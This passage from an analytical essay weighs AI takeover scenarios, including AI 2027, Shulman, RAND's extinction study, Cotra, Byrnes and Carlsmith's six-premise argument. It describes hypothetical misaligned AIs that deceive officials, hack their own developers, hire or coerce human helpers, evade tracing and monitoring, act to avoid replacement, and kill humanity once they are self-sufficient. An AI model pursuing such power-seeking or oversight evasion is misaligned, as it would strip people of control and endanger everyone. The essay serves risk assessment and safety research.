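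Agent-5 gains power by being useful. Senior officials talk to it for hours a day, and it gives them excellent advice that also favours its own expansion. In 2028 it persuades American commanders that China is building terrifying new weapons, and China's AI makes the same claim about America to leaders in Beijing. Both countries set up special economic zones, where Agent-5 and its counterpart direct human workers through phones and smart glasses. By the end of the year, the zones produce a million robots a month. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs arrange a peace treaty under which one new system replaces them both. The new system serves the two AIs rather than either country, and in 2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

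AI 2027 says that December 2027 was probably the last month in which people could have kept control. Agent-5 had no robot army then. It gains force later, with official permission, much as the AI does in Shulman's patient version.

| Scenario | Resources it uses | Steps it leaves vague | New technology it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's two misalignment stories | Hijacked computers, drones, consumer robots | How sabotage or a robot attack becomes lasting rule | Very cheap household robots with a weapon that inspectors miss |
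| Shulman's interview | Subverted software, stolen money, hired helpers, threats, deals with states, automated armies | How AIs defeat the security of their own servers; why a government would trust them | Rapidly expanding robot industry; much better biology |
| *AI 2027* | Trusted advice, lobbying, military contracts, economic zones, human labour | How two rival AIs check that their bargain holds; how factories multiply so quickly | Superintelligence; advanced robots, drones and pathogens |

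None of the three relies on molecular nanotechnology, but they differ in how much future engineering they require. Shulman said he had deliberately emphasised methods needing less innovation because public discussion had neglected them. He thought biological machines that could copy themselves and do physical work might be feasible, and that they would make everything much easier for an AI that had them.

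*AI 2027* compares its robot economy to a car factory, which makes its own weight in cars in less than a year. It expects economic growth to speed up by about one and a half orders of magnitude, or roughly thirtyfold, so an economy that now doubles every 20 years would double about every eight months. At that rate, robot output would rise almost fivefold between the end of 2028 and the middle of 2030, to about 5 million a month. That would be an overwhelming army, but it is fewer machines than the world's car factories make. It is hard to see how it could cover the prairies and large parts of the ocean by 2030, as the robot economy does in the story. A note in *AI 2027* suggests that growth might eventually resemble that of a new kind of algae that doubles twice a day, which is close to nanotechnology. The story's ending may need such technology, although its political takeover does not.

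### Killing everyone and taking control

In May 2025 RAND, an American policy research organisation, published a study of whether AI could cause human extinction. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, described the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They examined whether an AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, disease or deliberate heating of the planet, without asking whether it would want to.

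The team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, people are too numerous and spread out to all be killed, and the smoke would block less sunlight than the debris from the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs.

**Disease.** A pathogen that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people, and Vermeer thought a few thousand could eventually restore the species. A pandemic would have to kill about 99.9999% of people, including those who had isolated themselves, to leave fewer than 5,000 survivors. The team could not say whether this was likely but did not rule it out.

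**Heating the planet.** Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for centuries. A few hundred million tonnes of them could make the Earth uninhabitable. RAND called this "a true extinction threat" but said AI's part in it was unclear, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

The team concluded that to succeed, an AI would need to have extinction as its objective, control the relevant physical systems, persuade or deceive people for long enough to get their help and avoid detection, and keep running after its human maintainers were gone. Vermeer thought someone could plausibly build such an AI, perhaps by accident.

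To take control, an AI would not have to aim at human extinction, and it could leave its maintainers alive and at work while it built replacements. It would still need physical reach and human cooperation, the other two of RAND's four requirements.

The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) argues that conquerors seldom kill everyone, and that an AI could likewise take control first and cause extinction later, by any means and at any pace. Its example is the Netherlands, which had about 9 million inhabitants but surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. It also says RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods. One reader replied that even a superintelligence has a limited number of tools and that critics should name a better one.

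The Dutch example supports the argument less than it seems to. Germany already had a large army in the country and threatened to bomb more cities. The Dutch government carried on from London, and Allied armies ended the occupation five years later. An AI would have to defeat every government before it was safe from this kind of outside rescue.

An AI would also have to hold what it had taken. Patel pointed out to Shulman that the Taliban and the Viet Cong had outlasted a far better-equipped American military. Shulman replied that American forces could destroy any fixed position but, under legal and moral limits, could not stop people fighting from among the population. He expected an AI to be strongest at stopping such fighters, because it could watch everyone through billions of phones and cameras. This is plausible for an AI that already runs the police and the telephone networks, but it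 does not help one that controls only a single fortified site.

RAND's later work also moved away from extinction. *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) describes a project that models how people might gradually lose the ability to make their own decisions. The project is by Benjamin Boudreaux and Alvin Moon, the mathematician on the extinction study.

### How persuasive AI is

All these scenarios need human cooperation, and two large experiments from 2026 point in different directions about how easily AI could get it.

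In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI models compete with people to persuade nearly 7,000 participants. The human competitors included winners of a persuasion tournament, professional charity canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win cash prizes. The debaters moved participants' opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, while AI moved them by about 13. None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was higher than the AI average.

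The advantage seems to come mostly from volume. AI wrote almost 300 words per reply and answered in under a second, whereas debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI's replies to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had trained against it. Conversations with more factual claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones.

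AI also persuaded people to give money. In a further test, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something else, a conversation with AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and a conversation with a professional canvasser raised it by just under 7 pence. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months.

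In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to secret influence. They built a chatbot that 3,160 people used for everyday purposes. After a month, they instructed it to argue against some users' views on universal basic income (a regular payment from the government to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved support for a specific proposal by about 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation.

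One reason was lack of opportunity, since the chatbot raised the policy in only 3.4% of conversations and four in ten of its targets never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added features to encourage economic topics. People who did encounter the arguments still changed their minds much less than people in the open conversation. Users also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues acknowledged that their instruction was deliberately restrained and that they had not trained the model to be more persuasive.

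These results count against the idea that chatbots could quietly turn a whole population in favour of AI rule. They are weaker evidence about the people who matter most in the scenarios. In *AI 2027*, an official asks Agent-5 directly about China, weapons and regulation for hours at a time, which gives it many chances to persuade. *AI 2027* says its plot would work even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. Hackenburg and colleagues give good reason to think AI has passed that level in written argument. But giving 20 pence to a famous charity is a far smaller commitment than handing over a server farm, and neither experiment shows that people would keep helping an AI after they had time to think or after a colleague objected.

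### Hacking and automated weapons

Hacking plays a larger part in these arguments than persuasion, since Shulman's account begins with it and the headquarters Karnofsky describes may depend on it. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November 2026 that attacks using AI agents had increased markedly since September, according to the news site CyberScoop (*UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). AI had made familiar kinds of attack quicker, cheaper and more persistent, but the agency found no new kinds. It thought ordinary good security would stop almost all of the attacks.

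That is evidence for the part of Karnofsky's argument that relies on the number of AIs. An attacker with a huge supply of cheap labour can try to break into every badly defended organisation in the world, and many organisations neglect ordinary security. It is weaker evidence for the first step in Shulman's argument, in which AIs defeat the controls of the company that runs them. AI companies know that thieves want their models, and they can use AI to examine their own systems before an attacker does. People also directed the attacks that the agency described. The break-in at Hugging Face in July is a closer parallel, because the agents there chose the target themselves, though only to pass a test.

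A security researcher whom Steinhardt consulted was very unsure how far an AI-driven attack could spread. Security had improved since the early 2000s, when a worm called Slammer infected computers across the world within minutes. The researcher thought that infecting a large share of all computers might now be impossible, but that a strong enough attack might still succeed.

Weapons have changed faster than the scenarios assumed. Steinhardt wrote in 2023 that there were tens of thousands of drones in the world. Ukraine says it built more than a million in 2024. But human pilots steered most of them, so an AI would have needed the cooperation of thousands of soldiers to use such a fleet. The danger increases as software does more of the flying and chooses more of the targets. Armies have strong reasons to want this, because jamming can cut the link between a drone and its pilot.

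Civilian machines could become weapons too. RAND has warned that millions of robots may one day be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. In the same analysis, RAND expects robots to do more good than harm in most settings and says that existing security practices could reduce the risk if companies applied them properly. RAND has also considered a scenario in which AI controls drones, robots, and water and power systems. No country currently has enough capable robots for an AI to conquer it by seizing them, so *AI 2027* had to include a year of rapid factory building in its scenario.

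Governments do not automate everything they can. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement has no enforcement mechanism, but it shows that rivals can recognise a shared interest in keeping some weapons under human control. Shulman thought the great powers also shared an interest in avoiding AI takeover, but he worried that they would fail to act on it because neither side could verify the other's restraint.

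### Traceable money, disloyal helpers and defenders with AI

Patel objected that a bank account normally requires a human and that regulators watch large transfers. Shulman conceded that nobody could build a national army by stealing tens of billions of dollars. He meant smaller sums to pay people for particular jobs, and mentioned that North Korea already raises revenue by stealing cryptocurrency.

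In February 2025, North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. The FBI publicly named the culprit within a week, but investigators recovered little of the money. Tracing achieved little because the thieves worked for a state with its own territory and nuclear weapons. An escaped AI would have neither at first, and police could arrest the people who held its accounts. Money that AIs earn honestly belongs to the companies that run them. Tracing is therefore a serious obstacle until the AI has a protector, and a much smaller one afterwards.

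The human helpers are a greater weakness. Suppose, with invented figures, that each person who knows the truth has a 5% chance each year of confessing, boasting or getting caught. If these chances are independent, 20 helpers would have about a 36% chance of keeping the secret for a year (0.95^20), and 100 helpers would have less than a 1% chance. An AI could use far more helpers who believe they work for an ordinary company, because they have no secret to reveal, but they would have no reason to stay loyal when soldiers arrive.

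Governments would make stronger allies, but Patel doubted that even China or Russia would be foolish enough to help an AI build robots. Shulman answered that a country might agree for fear that a rival would agree first, and that an AI could offer benefits the country could check immediately, before asking for trust. The Aztecs' enemies made a similar calculation when they allied with a few hundred Spaniards, but they knew nothing about the Spaniards' homeland. A government approached by a rogue AI would probably know that the AI had just betrayed its developers.

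Defenders would also have AI, usually more of it. They could use it to repair software, watch for strange purchases of computing power and question other models. Velez and colleagues pointed out that a chatbot's secret persuasion has to appear in its answers, so outside auditors could look for sudden changes in them. Karnofsky and Shulman both assumed that the defenders' AIs would be part of the conspiracy, in which case more defensive AI makes matters worse. The defenders' AIs are most likely to be part of it where one model does the work, writes the security software and checks the results.

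Shulman thought AI rebels would be in an "astonishingly difficult" position. During training, they would have to keep producing whatever their human evaluators rewarded, including good plans for suppressing a robot rebellion. No human conspiracy has had to do this. He put the chance of a forcible takeover at about one in four or one in five.

Good detection helps only if people act on it. In *AI 2027*, the company's monitoring works well enough for researchers to raise the alarm in a memo. A whistleblower gives the memo to the *New York Times*, and 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem, but the committee still votes to keep using the model.

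## Keeping power and chips supplied without people

An AI that controlled every army in the world would still need electricity, spare parts and new chips, and at present people supply all three. Of the four problems that nanotechnology solved in takeover arguments that relied on it, keeping these supplied without people is the hardest to solve another way.

In December 2023, Yudkowsky argued that an AI needs its own manufacturing before it makes sense to kill the people who keep its computers turned on. He was replying in an online discussion to Oliver Sourbut, an AI safety researcher, who had suggested replacing exotic molecular machines with a plainer example, an AI that releases ten new pandemics a month, which would hardly go beyond existing biology. Yudkowsky said pandemics could not replace the machines in his argument because the AI would still need manufacturing. He pointed to algae,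 which are already microscopic solar-powered factories that copy themselves, and imagined a superintelligence redesigning them to build enough computing hardware to run on after humans had died.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, used the same point to argue against *AGI Ruin*. An AI's chips last about five to seven years, and much of the knowledge needed to make new ones exists only in engineers' heads. An AI might learn to make them itself, but it would risk its future unless it practised first, and people would notice that practice far more easily than they would notice the AI lying about its goals. An AI with no long-term goals might not care about its own survival, but it would also have less reason to seize the world's resources.

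Yudkowsky has since described a takeover that begins less abruptly. In the book he published with Nate Soares in 2025, a new superintelligence would probably need humans at first, according to The Spectator.

### What self-sufficiency requires

Ajeya Cotra, whose estimates Karnofsky used for his population of AI copies, proposed a definition in January 2026 in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. An AI population is self-sufficient if every human could drop dead and the AIs could go on making copies of themselves indefinitely. The definition covers machinery as well as ability, so an AI that knew how to mend power lines but had no robots to send would fail the test. With hardware like today's, the AIs would have to do at least the following without help:

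- generate electricity and deliver it to data centres;
- repair power plants, cooling systems, buildings and the robots that do the repairs;
- make chips, which means refining quartz into very pure silicon, slicing it into wafers, printing circuits on them with lithography machines, and making those machines too;
- mine the raw materials, and find substitutes as the best deposits run out;
- move everything between sites, on roads and bridges that need upkeep of their own;
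- build robots that can do all of this, including building more robots.

Doing most of these jobs is of little use if one essential job remains undone. In another 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra wrote that tractors and harvesters have raised farm output enormously, but output would still fall to zero if all the farm workers vanished, because the machines would sit idle. She called AI "adequate" in an industry once it could keep that industry going alone, however badly. A self-sufficient AI population must be adequate at every link in its supply chain at the same time. Cotra expects AI to become adequate at AI research first, perhaps within a couple of years, and expects the resulting AIs to learn physical skills from far less data than today's models need.

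In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, disagreed by decades about when AI might become fully self-sufficient. Cotra thought it more likely than not within ten years. Lee gave it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate was 50 years, and he saw a 10% or 20% chance that it would never happen.

Lee's doubts were mostly about robot bodies. A human hand has many touch sensors and can grip an object firmly enough to lift it without crushing it. A human body also works for decades, while a prototype robot may run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days. He noted that Starship's delivery robots, which are little more than boxes on wheels, worked well when he saw them six years earlier but are still not everywhere. Cotra suspected that poor control holds robots back more than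 poor bodies do, in which case better AI would make existing designs much more useful.

They also disagreed about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee imagined everyone in the semiconductor industry disappearing while the machines and textbooks remained, and thought the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra answered that companies will train AI on this knowledge because doing so is profitable, and that a sufficiently able AI could work out the rest by reading and trial and error. Her first answer is convincing for a leading chip factory, where the profits from automation would be huge, but less so for the thousands of obscure suppliers further up the chain. For those suppliers, Cotra relied on robots becoming general enough to handle unfamiliar work.

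### How long a robot workforce would take to grow

Suppose that AIs need 10 million capable robots to run everything on the list. Working around the clock, those robots would put in the hours of about 42 million full-time employees, which fits Cotra's guess that tens of millions of people keep today's AI systems running. If the AIs start with N robots, and the fleet doubles every d years, the time they need is

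t = d × log₂(10,000,000 ÷ N).

Starting with 10,000 robots, the fleet has to double about ten times. If it doubles once a year, that takes ten years.

| Robots at the start | Doubling every month | Every 6 months | Every year | Every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 years | 11 years | 22 years | 45 years |
| 10,000 | 10 months | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| 1 million | 3 months | 1.7 years | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |

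Halving the time a fleet of machines takes to double also halves the time it takes to reach a given size. A fleet that starts a hundred times larger needs between six and seven fewer doublings, however long each one takes. A nanomachine that copied itself every hour would go from one to 10 million in less than a day, so the number of machines the AI began with made little difference to the older nanotechnology arguments.

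The AIs must make new chips before their existing ones fail. If the existing chips last seven years, a fleet that starts at 10,000 and doubles yearly reaches its target three years after they fail. A fleet that starts at a million reaches it with more than three years left to make new chips.

The formula also leaves out wear. If each year every robot builds one more but half the fleet breaks down beyond repair, the fleet grows by only 50% a year, and 10,000 robots need 17 years to become 10 million. If every robot wears out within a year, the fleet never grows. Lee's worry about elbow motors that grind down after a week therefore matters as much as his worry about clumsy hands.

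### Letting people build the automated economy

An AI that can wait does not have to start with a small fleet of robots, because companies have their own reasons to automate mines, power stations and factories. Sourbut answered Yudkowsky by suggesting that an AI could manipulate people into building power supplies and data centres that nearly maintain themselves, or let them do it unprompted, and only then release pandemics. In another of his scenarios, the AI waits until capable robots are common and takes them over by hacking.

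How long an AI would have to wait before it could do without human workers depends partly on how fast factories can make robots. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimated that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, along with 81,000 four-legged robots, 570,000 robotic arms, 16 million drones and 33 million wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners. Humanoid output had been doubling every six months, but from almost nothing. Most buyers wanted humanoids for research or publicity because the robots could not yet do much useful work.

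Denain and Rivière then supposed that robots become able to do most manual work and that demand soars at the end of 2027. They used wartime production as a guide. American fighter plane output had been growing by 25% a year, and it grew 2.8-fold a year once the country mobilised for the Second World War. They thought factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 and could plausibly be making 5 to 10 million, but that more than 15 million would require unusually good luck.

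New factories take six to nine months to build in China at a rushed pace, and two years or more in most Western countries. The scarcest components are precision reducers, the gears that convert a motor's fast spin into the slow, strong movement of a joint. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them, and today's output of suitable reducers would be enough for about 500,000 robots a year if all of it went into humanoids. Very dexterous hands could triple the number each robot needs.

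The growth rate in *AI 2027* implies about 60 million robots a year by mid-2030, four times the output that Denain and Rivière thought would take unusual luck. But they assumed that ordinary people manage the expansion and left out robots that help build robots, while *AI 2027* has a superintelligence in charge. Under their middle estimate, a fleet of 10 million humanoids is still possible soon after 2030 if the robots are good enough by 2027.

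Robots are only part of what the AIs would need. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, estimated how fast a whole economy could grow if machines did all the work. He used the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. If an economy reinvests everything it makes, its stock of machines and buildings, after replacing what wears out, grows at a yearly rate g and doubles every ln 2 ÷ g years. Binder looked for the mix of industries that gives the highest g. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* (2026), he calculated a g of 0.79 for factories running as hard as they would in a national emergency, so output would double about every ten and a half months.

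This calculation assumes no new technology beyond the AI and robots. The cost of robots barely affects the result. A $30,000 robot that replaces labour worth $30 an hour pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or six weeks of continuous work. Even if robots and computing cost ten times as much, and factories are used no more intensively than they are now, the economy would double in just over two years. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar had estimated a similar growth rate in 2025, in work for Forethought on what they called the industrial explosion. They expected AI to direct human workers at first, followed by fully robotic factories and then nanotechnology.

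Yearly doubling applies to an economy that already consists mostly of machine tools, metals, robots and power plants. Today's economy makes consumer goods and services instead, and Binder found that overall output would take several years to first double. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and two more to double again. So an AI that took control on the day human-level AI arrived would still need years of building.

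Binder's figure is also a limit on speed rather than a forecast. Someone who reposted his interview with Forethought, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), commented that his work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is.

### Chips, electricity and the last few human tasks

A commenter on Binder's first post suspected that advanced chips would be the main bottleneck. Binder replied that chip production makes up only a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, so the economy could afford to expand it early. He added that he had not investigated this in detail. His reply addresses the cost of chip factories better than the time needed to build them, because their most important machines come from a handful of firms with long waiting lists, and more spending does not immediately create more suppliers. An AI economy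 might avoid this delay by using older, simpler chips, which many more factories can produce.

In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4* (2026), Binder calculated how long each industry takes to produce enough to replace itself, counting everything its suppliers use, and found that energy was the slowest. An economy that ran on present-day solar panels would double about every 17 months, compared with about seven months for one that burned fossil fuels under the same assumptions. He then designed a stripped-down solar power system with panels that last one year instead of 25. It could double every ten days to a month, even with transport delays, and uses no atomically precise manufacturing. However, it needs abundant robot labour and a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale. Binder thought that robots and chips, which have longer supply chains, might then limit growth.

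Growth this fast would bring the energy supply close to what nanotechnology offered. But Binder doubted that anything like natural algae could power an industrial economy, since algae cannot generate electricity or send energy over long distances. Yudkowsky's redesigned algae would therefore need an ability that no living algae have.

Some economists expect far slower growth. In *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), Jones and Tonetti argue that weak links hold the economy back, because production also depends on tasks that machines still do badly. In their baseline, growth eventually explodes, but output is only 4% higher in 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19% higher in 2060. Binder answers this kind of objection by pointing out that automation frees workers. If people still had to do one task in 20, everyone could move to that task, and production could grow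 20-fold before it ran short of labour.

His answer holds only while people are alive. An economy where machines do 95% of the work may grow almost as fast as a fully automated one, but it would stop if everyone died. Estimates of industrial growth are therefore a poor guide to when an AI could do without humans. Lee expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of a job and hire someone for the rest, because that is cheaper than perfecting the robot. If he is right, ordinary commerce could bring enormous growth while leaving AIs dependent on people for decades.

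Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) calls for estimates that would help settle such questions. Researchers would pick one technology, specify the number of AIs, their thinking speed and the machinery they can use, and work out how long those AIs would need to build it. Epoch AI could name only one public example, Binder's work on energy. A similar study of a chip industry run entirely by robots would be more useful for judging the risk of early extinction than another forecast of economic growth.

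### Keeping a human workforce

An AI that still needs people could keep some of them alive. One participant in the 2023 discussion proposed a scenario involving a pandemic and a drug that suppresses the disease without curing it. To get each dose, a small group of survivors, chosen as unlikely to cause trouble, would have to maintain the AI's hardware and build it a new industrial base. In Sourbut's version, the AI finds people willing to make a "Faustian bargain", arms them against everyone else, and turns on them when it no longer needs them.

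Whether either plan could work depends on how many people the AIs need. Cotra wanted researchers to track this number, because an AI could coerce or recruit a few hundred or a few thousand people. She suggested that AIs might eventually manage with about a thousand unskilled workers who wore cameras and earpieces and followed instructions. Lee thought such a society would need tens of millions of people, even with AI making all the decisions. Many small jobs have to be done in particular places, so a mine in Chile that needs a person for only 1% of its work still needs someone nearby.

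In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027*'s lead author, again described AI directing human workers by phone, as in that story, but this time in car factories converted to make robots. The workers would have no reason to think they were helping an AI replace them, and nobody would have to threaten them.

Coercion looks much less practical at today's level of automation. The drug would need factories and suppliers, and the survivors would have to include specialists from every essential industry, any of whom could quietly sabotage the work. An AI that governed through ordinary wages and laws would have a far larger workforce and no need to poison anyone. A captive workforce makes the most sense late in the process, when robots already do nearly all the work.

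### Making do with existing robots

Another participant in the 2023 discussion thought conventional robots would be enough if somewhat more intelligent software planned their work and controlled them. Yudkowsky flatly disagreed, writing that existing robots under a "moderately smart intelligence" could not rebuild a collapsed world economy, although one well-directed algae cell could.

The participant answered that an AI would not have to restart the world economy, since most of it exists to feed, house, treat and entertain people. The AI would only have to keep its own computers running until it had built something better. This is a fair point about the size of the task, but the participant admitted not knowing how quickly data-centre hardware fails or how much attention power plants need. The reply was that a superintelligence, unlike a moderately smart system, could probably rebuild with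 existing robots. On that view, an AI could sustain itself without nanotechnology, but it may need intelligence far above the human level. Nobody in the exchange estimated how many robots it would take.

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, made a more concrete case in 2025. He granted for the sake of argument that exotic nanotechnology does not exist. A superintelligence, he argued, could still use money, hacking and human helpers, much as in Shulman's account, to block rival AIs and release new pandemics. If the power grid then failed, the AI could rebuild from whatever chips, solar panels and remote-controlled robots were left.

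His opponent objected that the grid would collapse within days, that robots would stop working within weeks or months without the industries that support them, and that rebuilding from so little might take 300 to 3,000 years. Byrnes replied with a thought experiment in which everyone on Earth is dead and one AI, as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, is running on a single chip with a solar panel and two robots. Each chip and panel it salvages supports another copy of itself. Solar panels work for 30 years, and he thought chips could last for decades if the AI kept them cool and clean. Houses and data centres are full of spares. Students have built a robot for $20,000 that has no fingers but can vacuum, make coffee and cook.

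Byrnes suggested making new chips with electron-beam machines, which draw circuits directly onto silicon. They are very slow but far easier to build than the best lithography machines, and an AI that did not care about cost could fill square kilometres of warehouse with them. His opponent, who had assumed the AI would draw power from the grid, then conceded that an AI with its own solar supply could rebuild, though slowly and with difficulty.

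The concession depends on a human-level AI fitting on about one chip. Today's best models run on many chips linked by fast connections, and an AI that needed a whole rack of them could not grow by searching houses. Starting from two robots, the fleet would need about 22 doublings to reach 10 million. At one doubling a year, that would take about 22 years, which is within the life of a solar panel but well past the five to seven years that AI Impacts gave for chips. The scenario therefore works only if careful treatment makes chips last for decades.

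An AI with a choice would do better to wait until more of the economy could run without people. But it might act earlier if it feared discovery or replacement, as Shulman described. It could do so without a chip factory if it had good reason to think it could build one before its chips ran out. Under the scavenging argument, early extinction is therefore possible without nanotechnology, but it would be a desperate gamble for the AI.

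### Which arguments depend on self-sufficiency

Anyone who argues that an AI would kill everyone soon after it acts has to explain how the AI would keep running, unless it does not care about surviving. *AGI Ruin* relies on nanotechnology for this. In *AI 2027*, the AI has a robot economy before it releases its biological weapons. RAND's researchers listed the ability to run without human maintainers as a requirement for extinction. A version of *AGI Ruin* without nanotechnology would need either a scavenging campaign like the one Byrnes described or several years of robot-building, which people could see and might stop.

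Arguments that people could lose control to AIs don't need to assume that the AIs are self-sufficient. Cotra thinks AIs could plausibly take over the world and hold it securely while people still did key physical work. Human rulers have always depended on workers who outnumbered them. In Karnofsky's scenario, AIs with a headquarters can hire human staff, and in Christiano's scenario, where measurements are misleading, everyone still goes to work.

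People who keep the power on can also turn it off, so arguments that leave people in this role need another reason why they could not take back control. People might rely on AI for food and income, live under surveillance that catches organisers early, or never agree that anything was wrong. In Critch's Production Web and *Gradual Disempowerment*, AI becomes self-sufficient later, as a result of ordinary automation.

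Without nanotechnology, an AI that gained control would probably need years before it could survive human extinction. Cotra suggested that people could watch for signs of an AI making itself less dependent on them, since a misaligned AI would have to do this if it tried to take over in the near future.

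## Carlsmith's six-premise argument and its probabilities

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated the chance that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He chose that year because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether he was right. He combined the parts of the case into one argument with six premises, and gave each premise a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true.

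In Carlsmith's report, power-seeking means that an AI system gains or keeps power in ways its designers did not intend. Such a system would work against the people trying to stop it, unlike fallout from a nuclear accident, which is hard to clean up but does not try to spread or defeat the clean-up crew. Carlsmith thought people could contain other AI failures more easily, so his estimate leaves out routes to catastrophe that involve no power-seeking, including most of what Kulveit and colleagues later described.

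### Capability, planning and awareness

The argument concerns AI systems with three properties:

- **Advanced capability.** The system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world. Carlsmith's examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy.
- **Agentic planning.** It makes plans and carries them out in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
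- **Strategic awareness.** Its model of the world is good enough to show, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people.

A system with strategic awareness could predict, about as well as a person could, what it would gain from extra computers or what would happen if it resisted a shutdown. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, has no strategic awareness because it plans its moves but represents nothing beyond the board.

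Several programs can have these properties jointly. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a company replaces its chief executive with four systems. The first proposes plans, the second predicts their effect on earnings, the third predicts whether human judges would find them legal and ethical, and the fourth divides them into tasks. Together the systems run a profitable and lawful company, although none of them has that goal individually.

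Planning and awareness matter because of instrumental convergence, the idea that power helps with almost any goal, so systems with very different goals may all have a reason to seek it. Advanced capability matters because it makes an attempt to gain power worth worrying about. Carlsmith set the capability threshold below superintelligence, and even below human-level AI, because a system that was good only at hacking or designing viruses could still be dangerous. As a result, some systems that meet his definition would pose little threat.

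### The six premises

Multiplying the six probabilities gives the chance that all the premises are true.

| Premise | What has to be true by 2070 | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | People can build systems with all three properties, at a price someone will pay | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | Systems that would not seek power in use are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
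| High-impact failures | Some deployed systems seek power and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| Disempowerment | The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | This loss drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gave alignment difficulty 40%, even though he expected it to be very hard to build a system that would behave well in every physically possible situation. The premise concerns only the situations a system will actually meet, and people have some control over those. He compared this to hiring a contractor, Bob, who wants money for himself. The arrangement works because the employer pays Bob for the job, keeps him away from the company bank account and can call the police, but it would fail if Bob were a good enough hacker.

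He expected smaller, early incidents, which he called "warning shots", to give people a chance to react before high-impact failures occurred. A trillion dollars of damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and he thought the step from there to the loss of all human power was very large. But he also thought a world that had suffered that much damage from power-seeking AI would be in serious trouble.

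Carlsmith treated 5% as a rough estimate. His total ranged from about 1% with low values for every premise to about 40% with high values, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He would have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that did not fit the premises.

In May 2022 he added a note saying his estimate had risen to more than 10%. The note gives no reasons, but two of his other writings suggest some. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (Carlsmith, 2023), he wrote that he had come to put less weight on his gut feeling, which had been more sceptical than his explicit reasoning. He could picture the burned cities of a nuclear war, but he struggled to picture nanobots when he thought about AI. He came to see this as a fact about his imagination, since dangers often feel abstract until they arrive. He also noted that, by the rules of probability,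 someone who gives an event a 5% chance should think it no more than 50% likely that their estimate will ever reach 10%. Doubling an estimate within 13 months therefore doesn't prove that the earlier one was a mistake, but anyone who confidently expects to double their estimate should raise it now.

The other hint comes from a discussion of the report between Carlsmith and Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares (2021) argued that an AI able to do a trillion dollars of damage could probably go on to disempower humanity. Carlsmith replied that he was thinking about revising the disempowerment premise to reflect a closer link between damage on that scale and disempowerment. Raising that premise's probability from 40% to 80% would by itself raise the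 total to just over 10%.

### Power without a named technology

Carlsmith mentions no machine or weapon in any of the six premises. He defined capability by tasks that already bring people power, so the argument is the same whether an AI uses its engineering skill to build nanomachines or to win military contracts. All six premises could be true even if molecular nanotechnology is impossible.

In the part of his report on how an AI might gain power, Carlsmith listed technology development as one of eleven factors. The others were improving its own abilities, secrecy, hacking, computing power, money, automated infrastructure, human labour, social influence, coordination and destructive capacity. Karnofsky and Shulman also relied on most of the eleven.

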